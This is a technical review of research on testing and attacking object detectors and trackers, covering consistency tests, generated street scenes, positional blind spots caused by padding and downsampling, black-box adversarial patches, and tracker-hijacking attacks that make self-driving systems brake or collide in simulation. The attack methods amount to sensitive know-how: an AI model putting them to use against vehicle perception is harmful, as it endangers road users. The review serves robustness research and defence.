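A renderer records where every object is, but people have to label the objects in photographs. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, avoided the need for labels by testing for consistency. Their program, MetaOD, pastes a new object into a photograph without covering anything, so the detector should still report everything it reported before. MetaOD counts a failure when the earlier reports change, and it ignores whatever the detector reports about the new object. The elephant pasted into images in 2018 had disturbed other detections in the same way, but those researchers moved it in fixed steps, while MetaOD selects where to put the object.

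It first picks an object of a type already in the picture, such as another car for a street, and scales it to the average size of the others. It then looks for positions close to existing objects. To test this choice of positions, Wang and Su pasted a bird into 50 photographs, either near an existing object or at random. The nearby positions caused more failures in each of the eight detectors, with a total of 2,529 compared with 1,454 for the same number of random positions.

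When a position causes a failure, MetaOD moves the object to the middle of the group of existing objects and tests again. If the failure disappears, MetaOD moves the object back half the distance and repeats the test, which lets it search a line of positions with a few queries. About 22% of the objects still caused a failure in the middle of the group. For those objects, the failure did not depend on one exact position, although the test does not show whether the positions in between also caused failures.

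The full test used 500 photographs and the same eight detectors, four of them commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of 292,206 composite images, 38,345 (13.1%) caused a failure, and rates for individual detectors ranged from 10.5% to 15.6%. Wang and Su paid $538 for all the queries, about 1.4 cents per failure, so cost would hardly have deterred an adversary.

MetaOD favoured promising positions and made further images from those that had already worked, so the 13.1% is not the rate at which an ordinary new object disturbs a detector. The test also treats the detector's output before the insertion as correct. If a detector reports a chair that isn't there, and the false report disappears after the insertion, MetaOD records a failure even though the output has improved. A manual check of about 800 images found that the detectors had either stopped reporting existing objects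 or started reporting objects that did not exist, and that none of the failures came from labels or box positions.

Wang and Su then used the failures as training data. They took a detector trained on 900 street photographs and trained it for another 10,000 steps under three conditions. Its average precision on 100 other photographs was as follows.

| Images in the extra training | Average precision |
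|---|---|
| The 900 photographs alone | 9.3 |
| The photographs and 900 composites that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| The photographs and 900 composites not selected for failures | 8.6 |

Retraining on composites that had caused failures raised average precision, while retraining on unselected ones lowered it. But the test set was small, the paper reports one run for each condition, and all three scores are low. The composites also kept the labels of the original photographs, so the added car had no label and training treated it as background even though it was clearly visible. This may explain why the unselected composites did harm, and the selected ones might have helped more with complete labels. Higher average precision also does not by itself show that retraining has removed a blind spot.

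### Street scenes from image generators

Pasting gives little control over an object's angle, and building three-dimensional models by hand is laborious. In *Identifying Systematic Errors in Object Detectors with the SCROD Pipeline*, Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2023) assembled scenes with generative image models. SCROD cuts a car out of a photograph, redraws it in a chosen colour, and uses a model trained on many views of objects to draw it from another angle. It then sets the car's size and position and generates a background from a written description. To separate persistent errors from chance ones, it draws each scene with 16 random seeds, the numbers that determine the details an image generator fills in.

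The detector FCOS labelled a purple SUV on a foggy beach as a bus in all 16 versions. When the researchers made the car more than twice as large, FCOS labelled it correctly in 13 of 16. FCOS also labelled a purple coupé as a suitcase in all 16 versions of a foggy street, but after a 10-degree turn it was right in all 16. Some errors thus occur only within a small range of settings, and a grid with steps of 30 degrees could easily miss them.

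The 16 versions of these scenes are not independent tests, because the researchers varied only the background, and an odd reflection on the generated car would appear in every version. They did vary the car in another experiment, against plain backgrounds. There they argued that the generator had not caused the errors, because the worst settings for one detector often caused few errors in others. The small YOLOv5n failed on every version of one sedan against a blue background, while three of the other four detectors never failed on it. This makes a badly drawn car a less likely explanation, since it should cause errors in several detectors, but it doesn't rule out a flaw that affects only one.

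SCROD searched by brute force, and each completely new image took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At that rate, the 2,000 renders in the earlier example would take about 28 hours unless the program reused some of the intermediate pictures. SCROD also drew only one car at a time, so it could not test whether one car hides another.

Boreiko, Hein and Metzen (2024), in *Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation*, removed that restriction with BEV2EGO, a pipeline that places cars on an overhead map of a crossroads and calculates where each would appear to a camera at street level. It also corrects the angle, because a car that moves sideways shows the camera a different side even if it has not turned. The researchers generated 1,200 scenes with two cars close together and drew each with nine random seeds.

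A scene gets a high failure score only when the detector fails in most of its nine versions. For each version, they take the highest "car" score among the boxes that overlap the true one sufficiently, then subtract the median of the nine scores from 1. If the detector scores 0.9 in five versions and 0 in four, the median is 0.9 and the failure score is 0.1. If it misses one more version, the median drops to 0 and the failure score rises to 1. The table gives the average failure score as a percentage, at a required IoU of 0.5.

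| Detector | Average precision on COCO | Failure score on two-car scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, improved version | 46.7 | 11.2 |
| RT-DETR-l | 52.4 | 17.6 |
| YOLOv5x6 | 54.1 | 31.5 |
| YOLOv8n | 36.6 | 43.2 |
| YOLOv5n | 27.5 | 49.5 |

YOLOv5x6 had the best average precision on photographs, but its failure score was almost three times that of Faster R-CNN. Someone who chose a detector by its benchmark result would have picked one with more lasting errors in these scenes. Part of the gap may arise because the failure score is calculated directly from confidence scores. A detector that finds every car with a confidence of 0.7 has a failure score of 30, despite missing none at a threshold of 0.5. Counting the cars each detector misses at its normal threshold would show whether this explains part of the gap.

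Small changes again removed some of the errors. In one scene, Faster R-CNN labelled a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat, and changing the sports car's colour corrected the label.

### What a renderer adds and leaves out

A search for images on which the detector does badly also finds images that the renderer has drawn badly. For BEV2EGO, Boreiko and colleagues tested four ways of filling in the background around two finished cars, with nine images of each of 120 scenes. A standard tool often kept drawing beyond the outline and turned the car into a larger object. The tool from SCROD, which had no information about the road, sometimes put cars on trees or on the sea. If a detector reports a car floating on water as a boat, the error comes from the image. The combination they chose for BEV2EGO did best at preserving outlines and matching the requested scene, but any remaining errors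 can still affect the search. The only effect they could compare with photographs was one car hiding part of another.

When a detector often fails on random simulated scenes, the simulation itself may be part of the cause. YOLOv3 failed on more than a third of the random renders that Hamdi and colleagues produced, before any search for difficult cases. They had given every object a semi-metallic surface and allowed camera angles that are rare in photographs, so some of these failures probably came from the simulation. A tester can check for this by rendering ordinary scenes first. If the detector does much worse on them than on comparable photographs, the failures that a later search finds are hard to interpret.

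A search in a simulator can also miss weaknesses, because it finds only errors within the settings it varies. The road map of Dreossi and colleagues contained one model of car, and SCROD could not have found an error that occurs only with a second car. Both searches returned results that looked real within their limits, but a user could not learn from those results which weaknesses lay outside them.

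### When the detector learns during the search

These searches all keep the detector fixed. In *Coevolution of Camouflage*, Reynolds (2023) instead simulated predators hunting camouflaged prey and let both adapt. The prey are round disks with computer-generated patterns, placed on photographs of leaves, gravel or flowers. The predators are small neural networks that take a picture as input and return a single point, an estimate of the centre of the most visible disk. Like a detector, they have to find an object in an image, though they don't draw a box around it.

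The simulation keeps 400 patterns and 40 predators. At each step it places three patterned disks at random positions on a photograph, and three predators each guess where a disk is. If the most accurate guess lands inside a disk, that disk's pattern dies, and a recombination of the other two replaces it. The least accurate predator may die if it misses and its recent record is poor, and a slightly altered copy of another predator replaces it. The predators also train on pictures they have seen. Over a typical run of 12,000 steps, the patterns come to resemble the background while the predators specialise in finding them.

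Progress is hard to measure when the predators and the camouflage both change, because the predators' success rate can stay level while both improve. Reynolds therefore counted how often each pattern fooled an unchanging predator in ten trials. In two runs that differed only in their random numbers, the patterns improved quickly until about step 5,000 and slowly after that. Reynolds warns that this measure may reach its limit while the camouflage continues to improve.

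A guess counts as a hit if it lands anywhere inside the disk. The disk is 100 pixels wide in a 512 × 512 image, so a guess can be up to 50 pixels from the disk's centre. In early versions, the predators often guessed the centre of the image. Reynolds suggests that this was an easy default, since the centre is the average of all possible disk positions.

A predator could gain from guessing the middle of the image without looking at the picture. Three disks cover 9% of the image, so a random guess hits one of them 9% of the time. If the disks always lie fully inside the image, their centres fall in a square of 412 × 412 pixels, and a guess at the middle succeeds when one of those centres is within 50 pixels of it, which happens about 14% of the time. This isn't enough to thrive, because the current rules put a predator at risk below a success rate of 40%, but it beats random guessing and reduces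 the average distance to the nearest disk.

Reynolds responded by keeping the centre of every disk at least one disk width from the middle of the image, so a guess at the exact middle can never succeed. He called the behaviour a bug and wanted someone to understand it better and fix it "in a more principled way".

Under the same assumption about the edges, the workaround removes nearly a fifth of the positions where a disk could be. The predators never meet prey in the middle of the image, so training doesn't reward them for looking there, and the simulation cannot show whether they would find prey there. An adversary who knew the training rule would put an object in the middle. Pictures without disks would be a useful control, because they would show how often a predator guesses the centre when there is nothing to find.

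### Learning placements under a query budget

An adversary with black-box access may have far fewer queries than these simulations use. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, which searches for an adversarial patch's position, pattern and size together. It works on photographs and learns only from the detector's scores.

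PatchBandit's name refers to the problem of a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one, but trying them all equally wastes money. PatchBandit treats possible positions as the machines and the fall in the detector's score as the payout. It describes each position by a few features, such as its distance from the nearest object and the amount of texture around it, and learns how much each feature matters. A result at one position therefore also changes the estimates for similar positions. To keep exploring, the program draws the importance of the features at random from the range that still fits the results, and picks the position that looks best under that draw. As results accumulate, the range narrows and the choices vary less. If the score stops falling, the program enlarges the patch.

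An attack counted as successful if the score of the detector's most confident label fell by at least 0.25 and ended at or below 0.10. The success rate was 77.5% against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS but only 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

A version of PatchBandit without the features of each position worked about as well. It succeeded on 78.9% of images against YOLOv5, 89.6% against Faster R-CNN and 61.3% against YOLOS. The experiment gives no evidence that learning where to put the patch helped, whereas MetaOD clearly benefited from positions near existing objects. Perhaps position matters less when the attacker can also optimise the pattern. PatchBandit also had some help with positions, because the features came partly from the true boxes in the dataset. An attacker who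 sees only scores would have to draw those boxes by eye or take them from the detector.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its results give a median of 1,079 queries for YOLOv5, but its comparison with earlier attacks gives 49 for what appears to be the same test. For Faster R-CNN, it reports a typical fall in score of 0.075, which cannot be right if nine in ten attacks met a criterion that requires a fall of at least 0.25. The success rate against that detector should be confirmed before anyone relies on it.

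The trade-off between queries and patch size is clearer. On YOLOv5, a patch that started large and stayed at one size needed a median of 133 queries, but it covered 14.8% of the image and had a lower success rate, 71.1%. A version that enlarged the patch sooner cut the queries from 1,079 to 529 with almost the same success rate and median size. However, each search starts afresh with a new photograph, so a successful search yields a patch for only that image and does not show the range of conditions under which the detector fails.

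## Why detectors miss objects at particular image positions

A convolutional network, the type behind most detectors until recently, can respond differently to the same object depending on where it appears in the image, though engineers often assume otherwise. Downsampling and border padding, two ordinary parts of the network, contribute to this difference. So do the training photographs, because people tend to put their subject in the middle.

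### How a small shift changes what the network computes

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to that map. Because the weights are the same everywhere, an object that moves three pixels to the right produces the same response three positions further right. This property is called shift equivariance, and convolution alone has it except near the edge of the image.

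Networks also shrink their feature maps in stages, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the scene. The simplest way is to keep every second value. If a row with one bright spot is 0 0 4 0 0 0, keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0 4 0. If the spot moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0 0 0 4 0 0 and the same rule gives 0 0 0, which loses the spot. Most features in a real network spread over several positions, so a shift usually weakens or reshapes them without erasing them.

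Blurring the row before discarding values reduces the problem. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the two rows shrink to 0 2 0 and 0 1 1. Both outputs keep the spot, with the same total, but they still differ. In a network that halves the resolution of its maps five times, only shifts by a multiple of 32 pixels move the final map by a whole number of positions.

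Padding distorts a network's values near the edge of the image. Most networks surround each feature map with zeros, which a filter multiplies where it extends past the border. Suppose a filter averages three neighbouring values, and every value in the row is 6. In the middle the average is 6, but at the edge it is (0 + 6 + 6)/3 = 4. A second layer with the same filter gives 3.3 at the edge and 5.3 one place further in. The distortion spreads inward with every layer, so the network responds differently to identical parts of a blank wall depending on how close they are to the edge. It spreads faster after downsampling, because each position then represents more pixels.

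### The traffic light in the blind band

In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated why a traffic-light detector found a small, clearly visible light in one frame of a road video but missed it in the next. The main difference between the frames was that the car had moved forward and the light had shifted slightly up or down in the image.

*Albireo* (2026), a paper on a system for running detectors on video with limited computing power, attributes single-frame misses, or "detector flicker", to partial occlusion, lighting, motion blur or a change of scale. Alsallakh and colleagues isolated the effect of position by shifting the same picture up and down, which left the traffic light in it unchanged.

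The detector was an SSD, a fast design also used in the elephant tests. It predicts small objects from 512 feature maps, each with 45 × 80 positions. When the team averaged these maps over many road scenes, they found straight lines that matched nothing in the pictures.

They then fed the network an input of zeros. The first layer's output was uniform because the padding was also zero. But that layer adds constants to its output, so the zeros padded around the output differed from it, and the second layer's map had a one-pixel rim of different values. The rim thickened in later layers, and from about the eighth layer the lines began to spread inward.

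At each position, the SSD weighs the feature maps to score the categories "traffic light" and "background". Even for the blank input, the lines raised the background score and lowered the traffic-light score in a band near the top of the image. In a real scene, a clearly visible light in this band scored 7%, too low to count as a detection. When the team shifted the picture so that the light left the band, its score was high again. They also made test images that each had a single light at a different position, and the detector missed the light exactly where the band lay.

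The repair provides the best evidence that padding was responsible. The team replaced the zeros in the padding with a mirror image of the values along the border, and even before retraining, the detector could find lights in the old blind band. They then retrained it with mirrored padding and compared average precision at four IoU thresholds.

| IoU demanded | Zero padding | Mirrored padding |
|---|---|---|
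| 0.20 | 80.24% | 83.20% |
| 0.50 | 49.58% | 57.00% |
| 0.75 | 3.7% | 8.44% |
| 0.90 | 0.007% | 0.02% |

Average precision rose by about 3 points at the lenient threshold of 0.20, where almost any roughly placed box counts, so that gain must come largely from better detection. The gain of over 7 points at 0.50 suggests that the boxes also became more accurate, which fits the team's finding that the lines disturbed the predicted boxes as well as the scores. Because average precision covers the whole image, these figures don't show how completely detection recovered in the old band.

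Scores still rose and fell in a regular pattern across the image because the SSD predicts from a fixed grid. Lights near the right and bottom edges also stayed difficult to detect, which the team attributed to uneven padding. If padding adds one zero at each end of a row of 224 values, a filter three values wide that moves two places at a time uses the zero on the left but stops before it reaches the one on the right. With 225 values, it uses both.

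Uneven padding also makes the filters lopsided during training, because they process zeros more often on some sides than on others. When Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five image classifiers on inputs of 225 × 225 pixels instead of the usual 224 × 224, the filters became more symmetrical and accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. The gain is small, but padding matters less away from the edge, where most objects in those pictures lie.

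The team reports similar artefacts in face and mask detectors, but it measured the blind band in detail in only one model. As a car moves, the image of a traffic light should usually pass through such a band, but an object in front of a fixed camera can stay in it.

### Filters that respond to the border

Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, looked for filters that had learned to detect padding. They compared each filter's responses along the four borders with its strongest and weakest responses elsewhere. They needed the responses from elsewhere because a row of zeros looks like a sharp edge, and many filters respond to edges anywhere in an image.

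About 2% of the filters in three widely used classifiers reacted distinctively to the border: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. These counts depend on the cutoff the researchers chose, and a slightly looser one more than doubled the number in ResNet-50. Around three quarters of these filters responded to only one side. In the examples the researchers examined closely, the response disappeared when they padded the image with reflected content instead of zeros.

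Such filters give later layers information about how far an object is from the edge. That can improve accuracy when position is a useful clue, such as when skies are always at the top and sofas near the floor. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that constant padding persists because it gives better results on test images from the same source as the training images. Training and running a network can also be up to 50% faster with zeros than with other kinds of padding, according to Alsallakh and colleagues.

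### What one-pixel shifts reveal about the cause

The traffic-light study explains one blind band, whereas Manfredi and Wang tested one-pixel shifts on all 5,000 images in COCO's validation set. Average precision ranks the detections from all images together, so they could not choose the best and worst shifts for each image separately. Four positions per image give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations, too many to test, so they chose the best position for one image at a time while holding the others fixed. This shortcut can miss the true extremes, so the real gaps between the best and worst average precision may be slightly larger than the 5.1 to 8.1 points they reported.

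On a sample of 100 images, RetinaNet's gap between the best and worst positions grew from 6.2 points for shifts of up to one pixel to 21.5 points for shifts of up to 15. Part of this growth comes from the increase from 4 to 256 possible positions per image, which makes the best and worst results more extreme even if each shift is no more harmful. But an adversary can also choose among these positions, and using the worst one for every image lowered average precision from 64.2 to 53.6.

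Manfredi and Wang then changed one suspected cause at a time and measured the one-pixel gap again.

| Change | Detector | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur before downsampling | Faster R-CNN | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Output grid as fine as the image | CenterNet | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Aerial photographs instead of COCO | RetinaNet | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Aerial photographs instead of COCO | Faster R-CNN | 6.4 | 5.8 |
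| Aerial photographs instead of COCO | CenterNet | 8.1 | 5.8 |

Blurring reduced Faster R-CNN's gap by more than a quarter and left its ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so downsampling explains part of the problem. The paper also reports that RetinaNet's gap fell from 5.1 to 3.4 points. But the best and worst scores it lists for the blurred version, 58.6 and 51.4, are 7.2 points apart, so that result needs checking.

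Another possible explanation is that the detector's output grid is too coarse. CenterNet normally makes one prediction for every four pixels in each direction, so moving an object by one pixel can shift it from one grid position to the next. Giving every pixel its own prediction barely helped, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

Aerial photographs show objects in no particular arrangement, whereas photographers tend to centre them. On these images, the gap fell for all three detectors, but most of it remained. The comparison is rough because the aerial images also contain different types of object and the researchers had to retrain the detectors on them. Still, centring is unlikely to be the main reason a one-pixel shift changes the output. None of the tests changed the padding, so they cannot show how much it contributed.

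Random cropping during training, which shows the network objects at many positions, does not seem to solve the problem. CenterNet was the only one of the three detectors trained with extensive use of such augmentation, and it had the largest gap on COCO, although its design differs in other ways. Manfredi and Wang had more success running each detector on four shifted copies of an image and merging the boxes. This raised CenterNet's average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 53.0 to 55.2, but processing took four times as long.

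### Why objects near the edge are harder to detect

In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured how detection performance varies across the whole image, rather than the effect of a small shift. They divided each image into five nested zones and calculated average precision separately for the objects centred in each. The innermost zone is a rectangle with a fifth of the image's width and height, or 4% of its area. The outermost is a frame that covers 36%.

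| Detector | Whole image | Outermost zone | Innermost zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 40.1 | 29.8 | 45.7 |
| GFocal | 40.1 | 31.1 | 43.8 |
| YOLOv5-m | 45.2 | 36.0 | 46.7 |
| Deformable DETR | 46.1 | 36.3 | 51.2 |

All four detectors did best in the centre of the image and worst at the edge. DETR, an early transformer-based detector, had the same overall average precision (the usual benchmark score) as the convolutional GFocal, but a larger difference between centre and edge. Each detector's average precision was below its overall score in every zone of the outer 96% of the image.

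Zheng and colleagues found a difference of more than 10 points between zones even when they compared only objects of similar size. Size may still contribute to the overall gap, because large objects are easier to detect and the innermost zone contains more of them. A box that fills half the width of an image, for example, cannot have its centre near the left or right edge.

They next separated an object's position from its appearance by cutting 14,976 objects out of the PASCAL VOC test photographs, scaling them to the same size and placing them on black images in a three-by-three grid. GFocal did worst in the middle cell, where it should have done best if position itself caused the difference. But objects that came from the centre of the original photographs were easier to detect in every cell.

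Whatever makes objects at the edge difficult to detect therefore remains when they are cut out and moved to the middle. Some of the difference may be easy to see, although Zheng and colleagues describe it as imperceptible to people. The frame of a photograph often cuts off objects at its edge, and these objects are still incomplete after they are moved. The researchers acknowledge that they could not measure the effects of blur or occlusion because the datasets do not label them.

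The grid test is consistent with the traffic-light study. It covered only nine positions, so it could easily have missed a narrow band, and it used a different detector. The two studies describe different weaknesses. Padding can create a blind spot at a particular place in the image, whereas the general decline towards the edge seems to depend more on what objects there look like and how often the detector has learned from them.

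Training images contain fewer objects near the edges than near the centre. *HiddenObjects* (2026) finds a strong concentration near the centre in COCO, PASCAL VOC and the detection part of ImageNet. Specialised datasets can be even more skewed. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) reports that 70% of the objects in its initial dataset lay in a very narrow central area, although the system's specification called for an even spread. The system's developers added altered images to even out the positions because they feared the network would learn to associate a target with its place in the picture.

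Zheng and colleagues showed that the amount of training in each zone of the image affects how well a detector finds objects there. During training, a detector learns to find an object from the grid positions that count as matching it. When they reduced the number of matching positions near the border, the centre's advantage grew. Detection became better at the edge than in the centre when they reduced the number in the centre instead.

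They then allowed more matches towards the edge. On PASCAL VOC, average precision in the outermost zone rose from 34.3 to 37.6, and the innermost zone lost less than a point. On COCO, the same method made the zones more equal mainly by lowering the innermost zone from 43.8 to 42.9, since the outermost rose only from 31.1 to 31.2.

Changing the padding in GFocal's final layers had a similar effect. The variance between the zones fell from 16.9 to 12.4, but precision also fell in every zone, from 31.1 to 30.4 in the outermost and from 43.8 to 41.2 in the innermost. The lower variance therefore did not reflect better detection at the edge. The researchers left the padding in the earlier layers unchanged, so the test does not rule out a contribution from those layers.

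### Whether the problem persists in current detectors

No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to settle whether current YOLO and transformer detectors still react to one-pixel shifts as strongly as detectors did in 2020. Recent work on small shifts mostly tests image classifiers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests transformers on shifts of up to six pixels and of a fraction of a pixel, and *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) studies convolutional classifiers on shifted images. Their results do not transfer directly to detectors, because a classifier can keep the right label while a detector with similar inner layers loses a box.

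The closest recent evidence on detectors comes from larger moves. When Zlotnikov and colleagues moved single objects within their photographs, the five detectors kept most of their average precision but returned 9.3% fewer boxes on average. Turning an object reduced average precision much more, to 57% of its original level. These averages can hide particular positions where a detector fails.

Mütze and colleagues found such local failures in recent open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever the user describes in words. They first generated different objects at one fixed place in each of 179 street scenes, 20 times per scene, and did this with four settings of the image generator. The same scenes caused most of the misses under every setting, and correlations between settings ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. Misses of the generated objects correlated less strongly with misses of the real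 objects at those places (0.44 to 0.61), so the generated images may have added difficulties of their own.

They then separated the effect of the scene from that of the position by testing objects at random places on the road, 2,000 for each scene. In scenes where the detector had missed almost everything at the original place, it found objects reliably in other areas. Grounding DINO, one of the most accurate models in the study, almost always missed objects towards the lower right of one scene where it had done well at the original place.

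Padding alone cannot explain these areas. It disturbs a given network at the same positions in all images of the same size, but the areas that Mütze and colleagues found moved with the scene and even with the wording of the request. Their method also excluded a wide margin along the image's edges, where padding should have its strongest effect. Their results show that position still matters in recent detectors, but they don't show whether padding or downsampling contributes.

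Repeating the one-pixel test on a current detector would take only 20,000 images, four versions of each picture in COCO's validation set, and would show how much small shifts affect detection overall. To find a blind band like the one for the traffic light, a tester would also have to place the same object at every position, against several backgrounds and at the deployed system's input size. If the band stayed in the same place when the background changed, that would suggest the cause is probably the network's design rather than the scene.

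## Attacks that stay within a tracker's matching tolerance, from 2019

When a detector misses a traffic light for a few frames, the tracker still reports the light to the car. Jia and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that earlier attacks had targeted only the detector. They also found that an adversary can make the tracker lose an object within a few frames by shifting the object's box, as long as the shift stays within the tolerance for matching detections to tracked objects. Hiding the box for the same time usually has no effect.

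### Why brief hiding achieves little

At 30 frames a second, a tracker with a reserved age R of 60 frames and a hit count H of 6 keeps a track for 2 seconds without a match and starts a track for a new object after 0.2 seconds. While an object is hidden, the tracker moves its box at the last known velocity. If the detector finds the object again within 2 seconds, close to its predicted position, the track continues and the count of missed frames resets to zero.

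Plain hiding therefore has to work in 60 frames in a row. Jia and colleagues express this as a required success rate of over 98%, from the fraction 59/60. The real limit is less sharp, because the attack depends on the chance of an unbroken run. If success in each frame is independent of the others, the chances of such a run are as follows.

| Success rate per frame | Chance of hiding the object for a given 60 frames | Average time until the first such run is complete |
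|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 3 minutes |
| 95% | 4.6% | 14 seconds |
| 98% | 30% | 4 seconds |
| 99% | 55% | 3 seconds |

In the best road test that Jia and colleagues cite, the attack succeeded 72% of the time from a car driving at 30 km/h. If each frame independently had a 72% chance of success, the chance of 60 successes in a row would be about three in a billion. In practice, the detector's misses cluster, which improves the adversary's odds. If an object stays in a blind spot for two seconds, the tracker drops its track without any further attack.

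The 98% figure also depends on R. Working systems often use lower values, so Jia and colleagues also ran their tests with R = 5 and H = 2. At R = 5, an attack that hides the object in 90% of frames has a 59% chance of hiding it in all of any given five frames.

### How a tolerated shift becomes a false velocity

Jia and colleagues proposed tracker hijacking, an attack that replaces the object's true box with a similar one slightly to the side. The adversary shifts the box as far as possible while the tracker still matches it to the existing track. The tracker treats the shift as motion and gives the track a velocity in the adversary's chosen direction. When the true box returns, the track's predicted position may be too far away to match it.

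A toy example shows how quickly this happens. A box 100 pixels wide stands still, and the tracker matches a detection to its prediction only if their IoU is at least 0.3. After each match, the tracker corrects its position by 0.6 of the gap between prediction and detection, and its velocity by 0.2 of that gap per frame. These fractions, called gains, are assumed values. A Kalman filter, which most trackers use for this step, calculates its gains from the detector's expected accuracy.

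The adversary first supplies a box 50 pixels to the right, which has an IoU of 0.33 with the prediction, enough to match. The tracker moves its position estimate 30 pixels to the right and sets the velocity to 10 pixels per frame, so it predicts that the object will be 40 pixels from its true place in the next frame. If the attack stops here, the true box has an IoU of 0.43 with the prediction, and the track recovers.

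Suppose the adversary instead supplies a second box, 50 pixels beyond the new prediction. The position becomes 70 and the velocity 20, so the next prediction is 90 pixels off. The true box now has an IoU of 0.05, so the tracker rejects it.

A stricter threshold might seem to help, since it forces the adversary to use smaller shifts.

| IoU demanded | Shift used | Prediction error after one shift | Prediction error after two shifts |
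|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 50 pixels | 40 pixels (IoU 0.43, track recovers) | 90 pixels (IoU 0.05, track lost) |
| 0.5 | 33 pixels | 26 pixels (IoU 0.58, track recovers) | 59 pixels (IoU 0.25, track lost) |

The track is lost after two shifts in both cases, because the stricter threshold also makes it harder for the true box to match again. If d is the largest shift that association accepts, the prediction is off by 0.8d after one shift and 1.8d after two. The true box can match only within d, so the attack takes two frames at every threshold. A stricter threshold does reduce the false velocity, here from 20 to 13 pixels per frame.

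The gains have a larger effect. With gains of 0.9 and 0.2, the prediction is off by 1.1d after a single shift, so the attack takes one frame. With gains of 0.3 and 0.05, the errors after one, two and three shifts are 0.35d, 0.75d and 1.2d, so the attack takes three frames.

The adversary can also break the track by shifting the box once, by 50 pixels, and then hiding the object for two frames. The tracker follows the false velocity, so its predictions in the three frames after the shift are 40, 50 and 60 pixels off. An error of 60 pixels is too large for a match at a threshold of 0.3.

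The tracker then keeps the old track for up to R frames without a match and moves it at the false velocity, while the real object has no track until the detector has found it in H frames. Jia and colleagues describe two ways to exploit this. In a move-in attack, the track of a parked car drifts into the road, and an approaching car may brake unnecessarily. In a move-out attack, the track of the car in front drifts aside, and the car behind may hit it.

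Move-in appears to be the easier way to cause harm, because the false track can last for 2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The car travels only 2.8 metres in the 0.2 seconds before the real object gets a new track, so a collision in that case would seem to require a short gap between the cars or a longer attack.

### What the recorded driving clips showed

Jia and colleagues took 100 random clips from a large collection of driving videos and selected 20, 10 for each kind of attack. The detector was YOLOv3, and the tracker combined a Kalman filter with IoU matching. They counted an attack as successful if the target's true box no longer matched any existing track after the attack stopped.

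On average, the attack had to fool the detector in two to three consecutive frames with either setting of R and H. It succeeded nearly every time with three attacked frames, whereas simply hiding the object succeeded in at most 25% of cases when it lasted fewer than R frames. Those successes occurred only when the view changed direction while the object was hidden, so that the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

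Attacking a single frame succeeded on 50% of clips at one Kalman filter setting and on 30% at another that trusts the detector more. The toy case would predict the opposite, since greater trust means a larger Kalman gain. But with 20 clips, the difference is only four successes.

Move-in took fewer frames than move-out. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the parked car's outward drift in the picture, against the direction of the attack. The drift probably helps because it speeds up as the camera approaches, so the tracker's prediction lags behind the car, in the direction of the attack. A steady drift would not help, because a tracker that has learned it includes it in every prediction.

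### From a chosen box to a working patch

The near-perfect success rate applies to frames in which the detector has already reported the false box. The attacker must first produce that box with an adversarial patch, which has to suppress the true box and create another at an exact position and size. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking*, noted that the original study had not evaluated its method for making such patches. They developed another method and reported 85% success on ten recorded clips.

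The same team then tested the 2019 patches in *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The patches hijacked the track in about 21% of cases on recorded video and never with a real vehicle. The box tended to disappear under some weightings of the method's two goals, while under others nothing changed or several boxes appeared. An adversary who cannot control the detector precisely therefore gains little from the tracker's tolerance.

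*ControlLoc* first looks for the most sensitive place on the rear of the target vehicle, then works on the two goals one at a time. Across four detectors, four trackers and two collections of driving videos, it succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. Move-in was no longer faster than move-out (2.8 frames against 2.7).

For the physical test, Ma and colleagues mounted a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car, because the pattern has to change from one frame to the next. The monitor showed an ordinary advertisement with a few altered frames. They filmed it from a moving vehicle in 72 combinations of lighting, background and sideways distance, with five clips of each, then tested the recordings on the detector and tracker from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. The attack succeeded in 79% of the clips, with about 87% for move-in and 71% for move-out. It worked best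 in cloudy weather, because sunlight washed out the screen and darkness caused glare.

These figures show that physical hijacking is possible, but they don't measure how often it would cause an accident. Ma and colleagues studied accidents in a simulator by feeding displaced tracks, based on their road results, directly into Apollo. The paper's abstract gives a collision rate of 72.5% and an emergency-stop rate of 96.3%, but its results section gives 72.1% for move-out and 82.9% for move-in. The emergency-stop rate therefore needs checking. The team did not test a commercial driving system.

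Ma and colleagues found that 87% of the 15 best trackers with published code on MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking benchmark, use hit counts and reserved ages in this way.

### Swapping the tracks of two pedestrians

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed in *Tracklet-Switch Adversarial Attack against Pedestrian Multi-Object Tracking Trackers* that an adversary can swap the tracks of two people whose paths cross in a crowd. When their boxes overlap, each person is already close to the other's predicted position, so a small change can reverse the match. In one example, altering two frames swapped two tracks until the end of the video.

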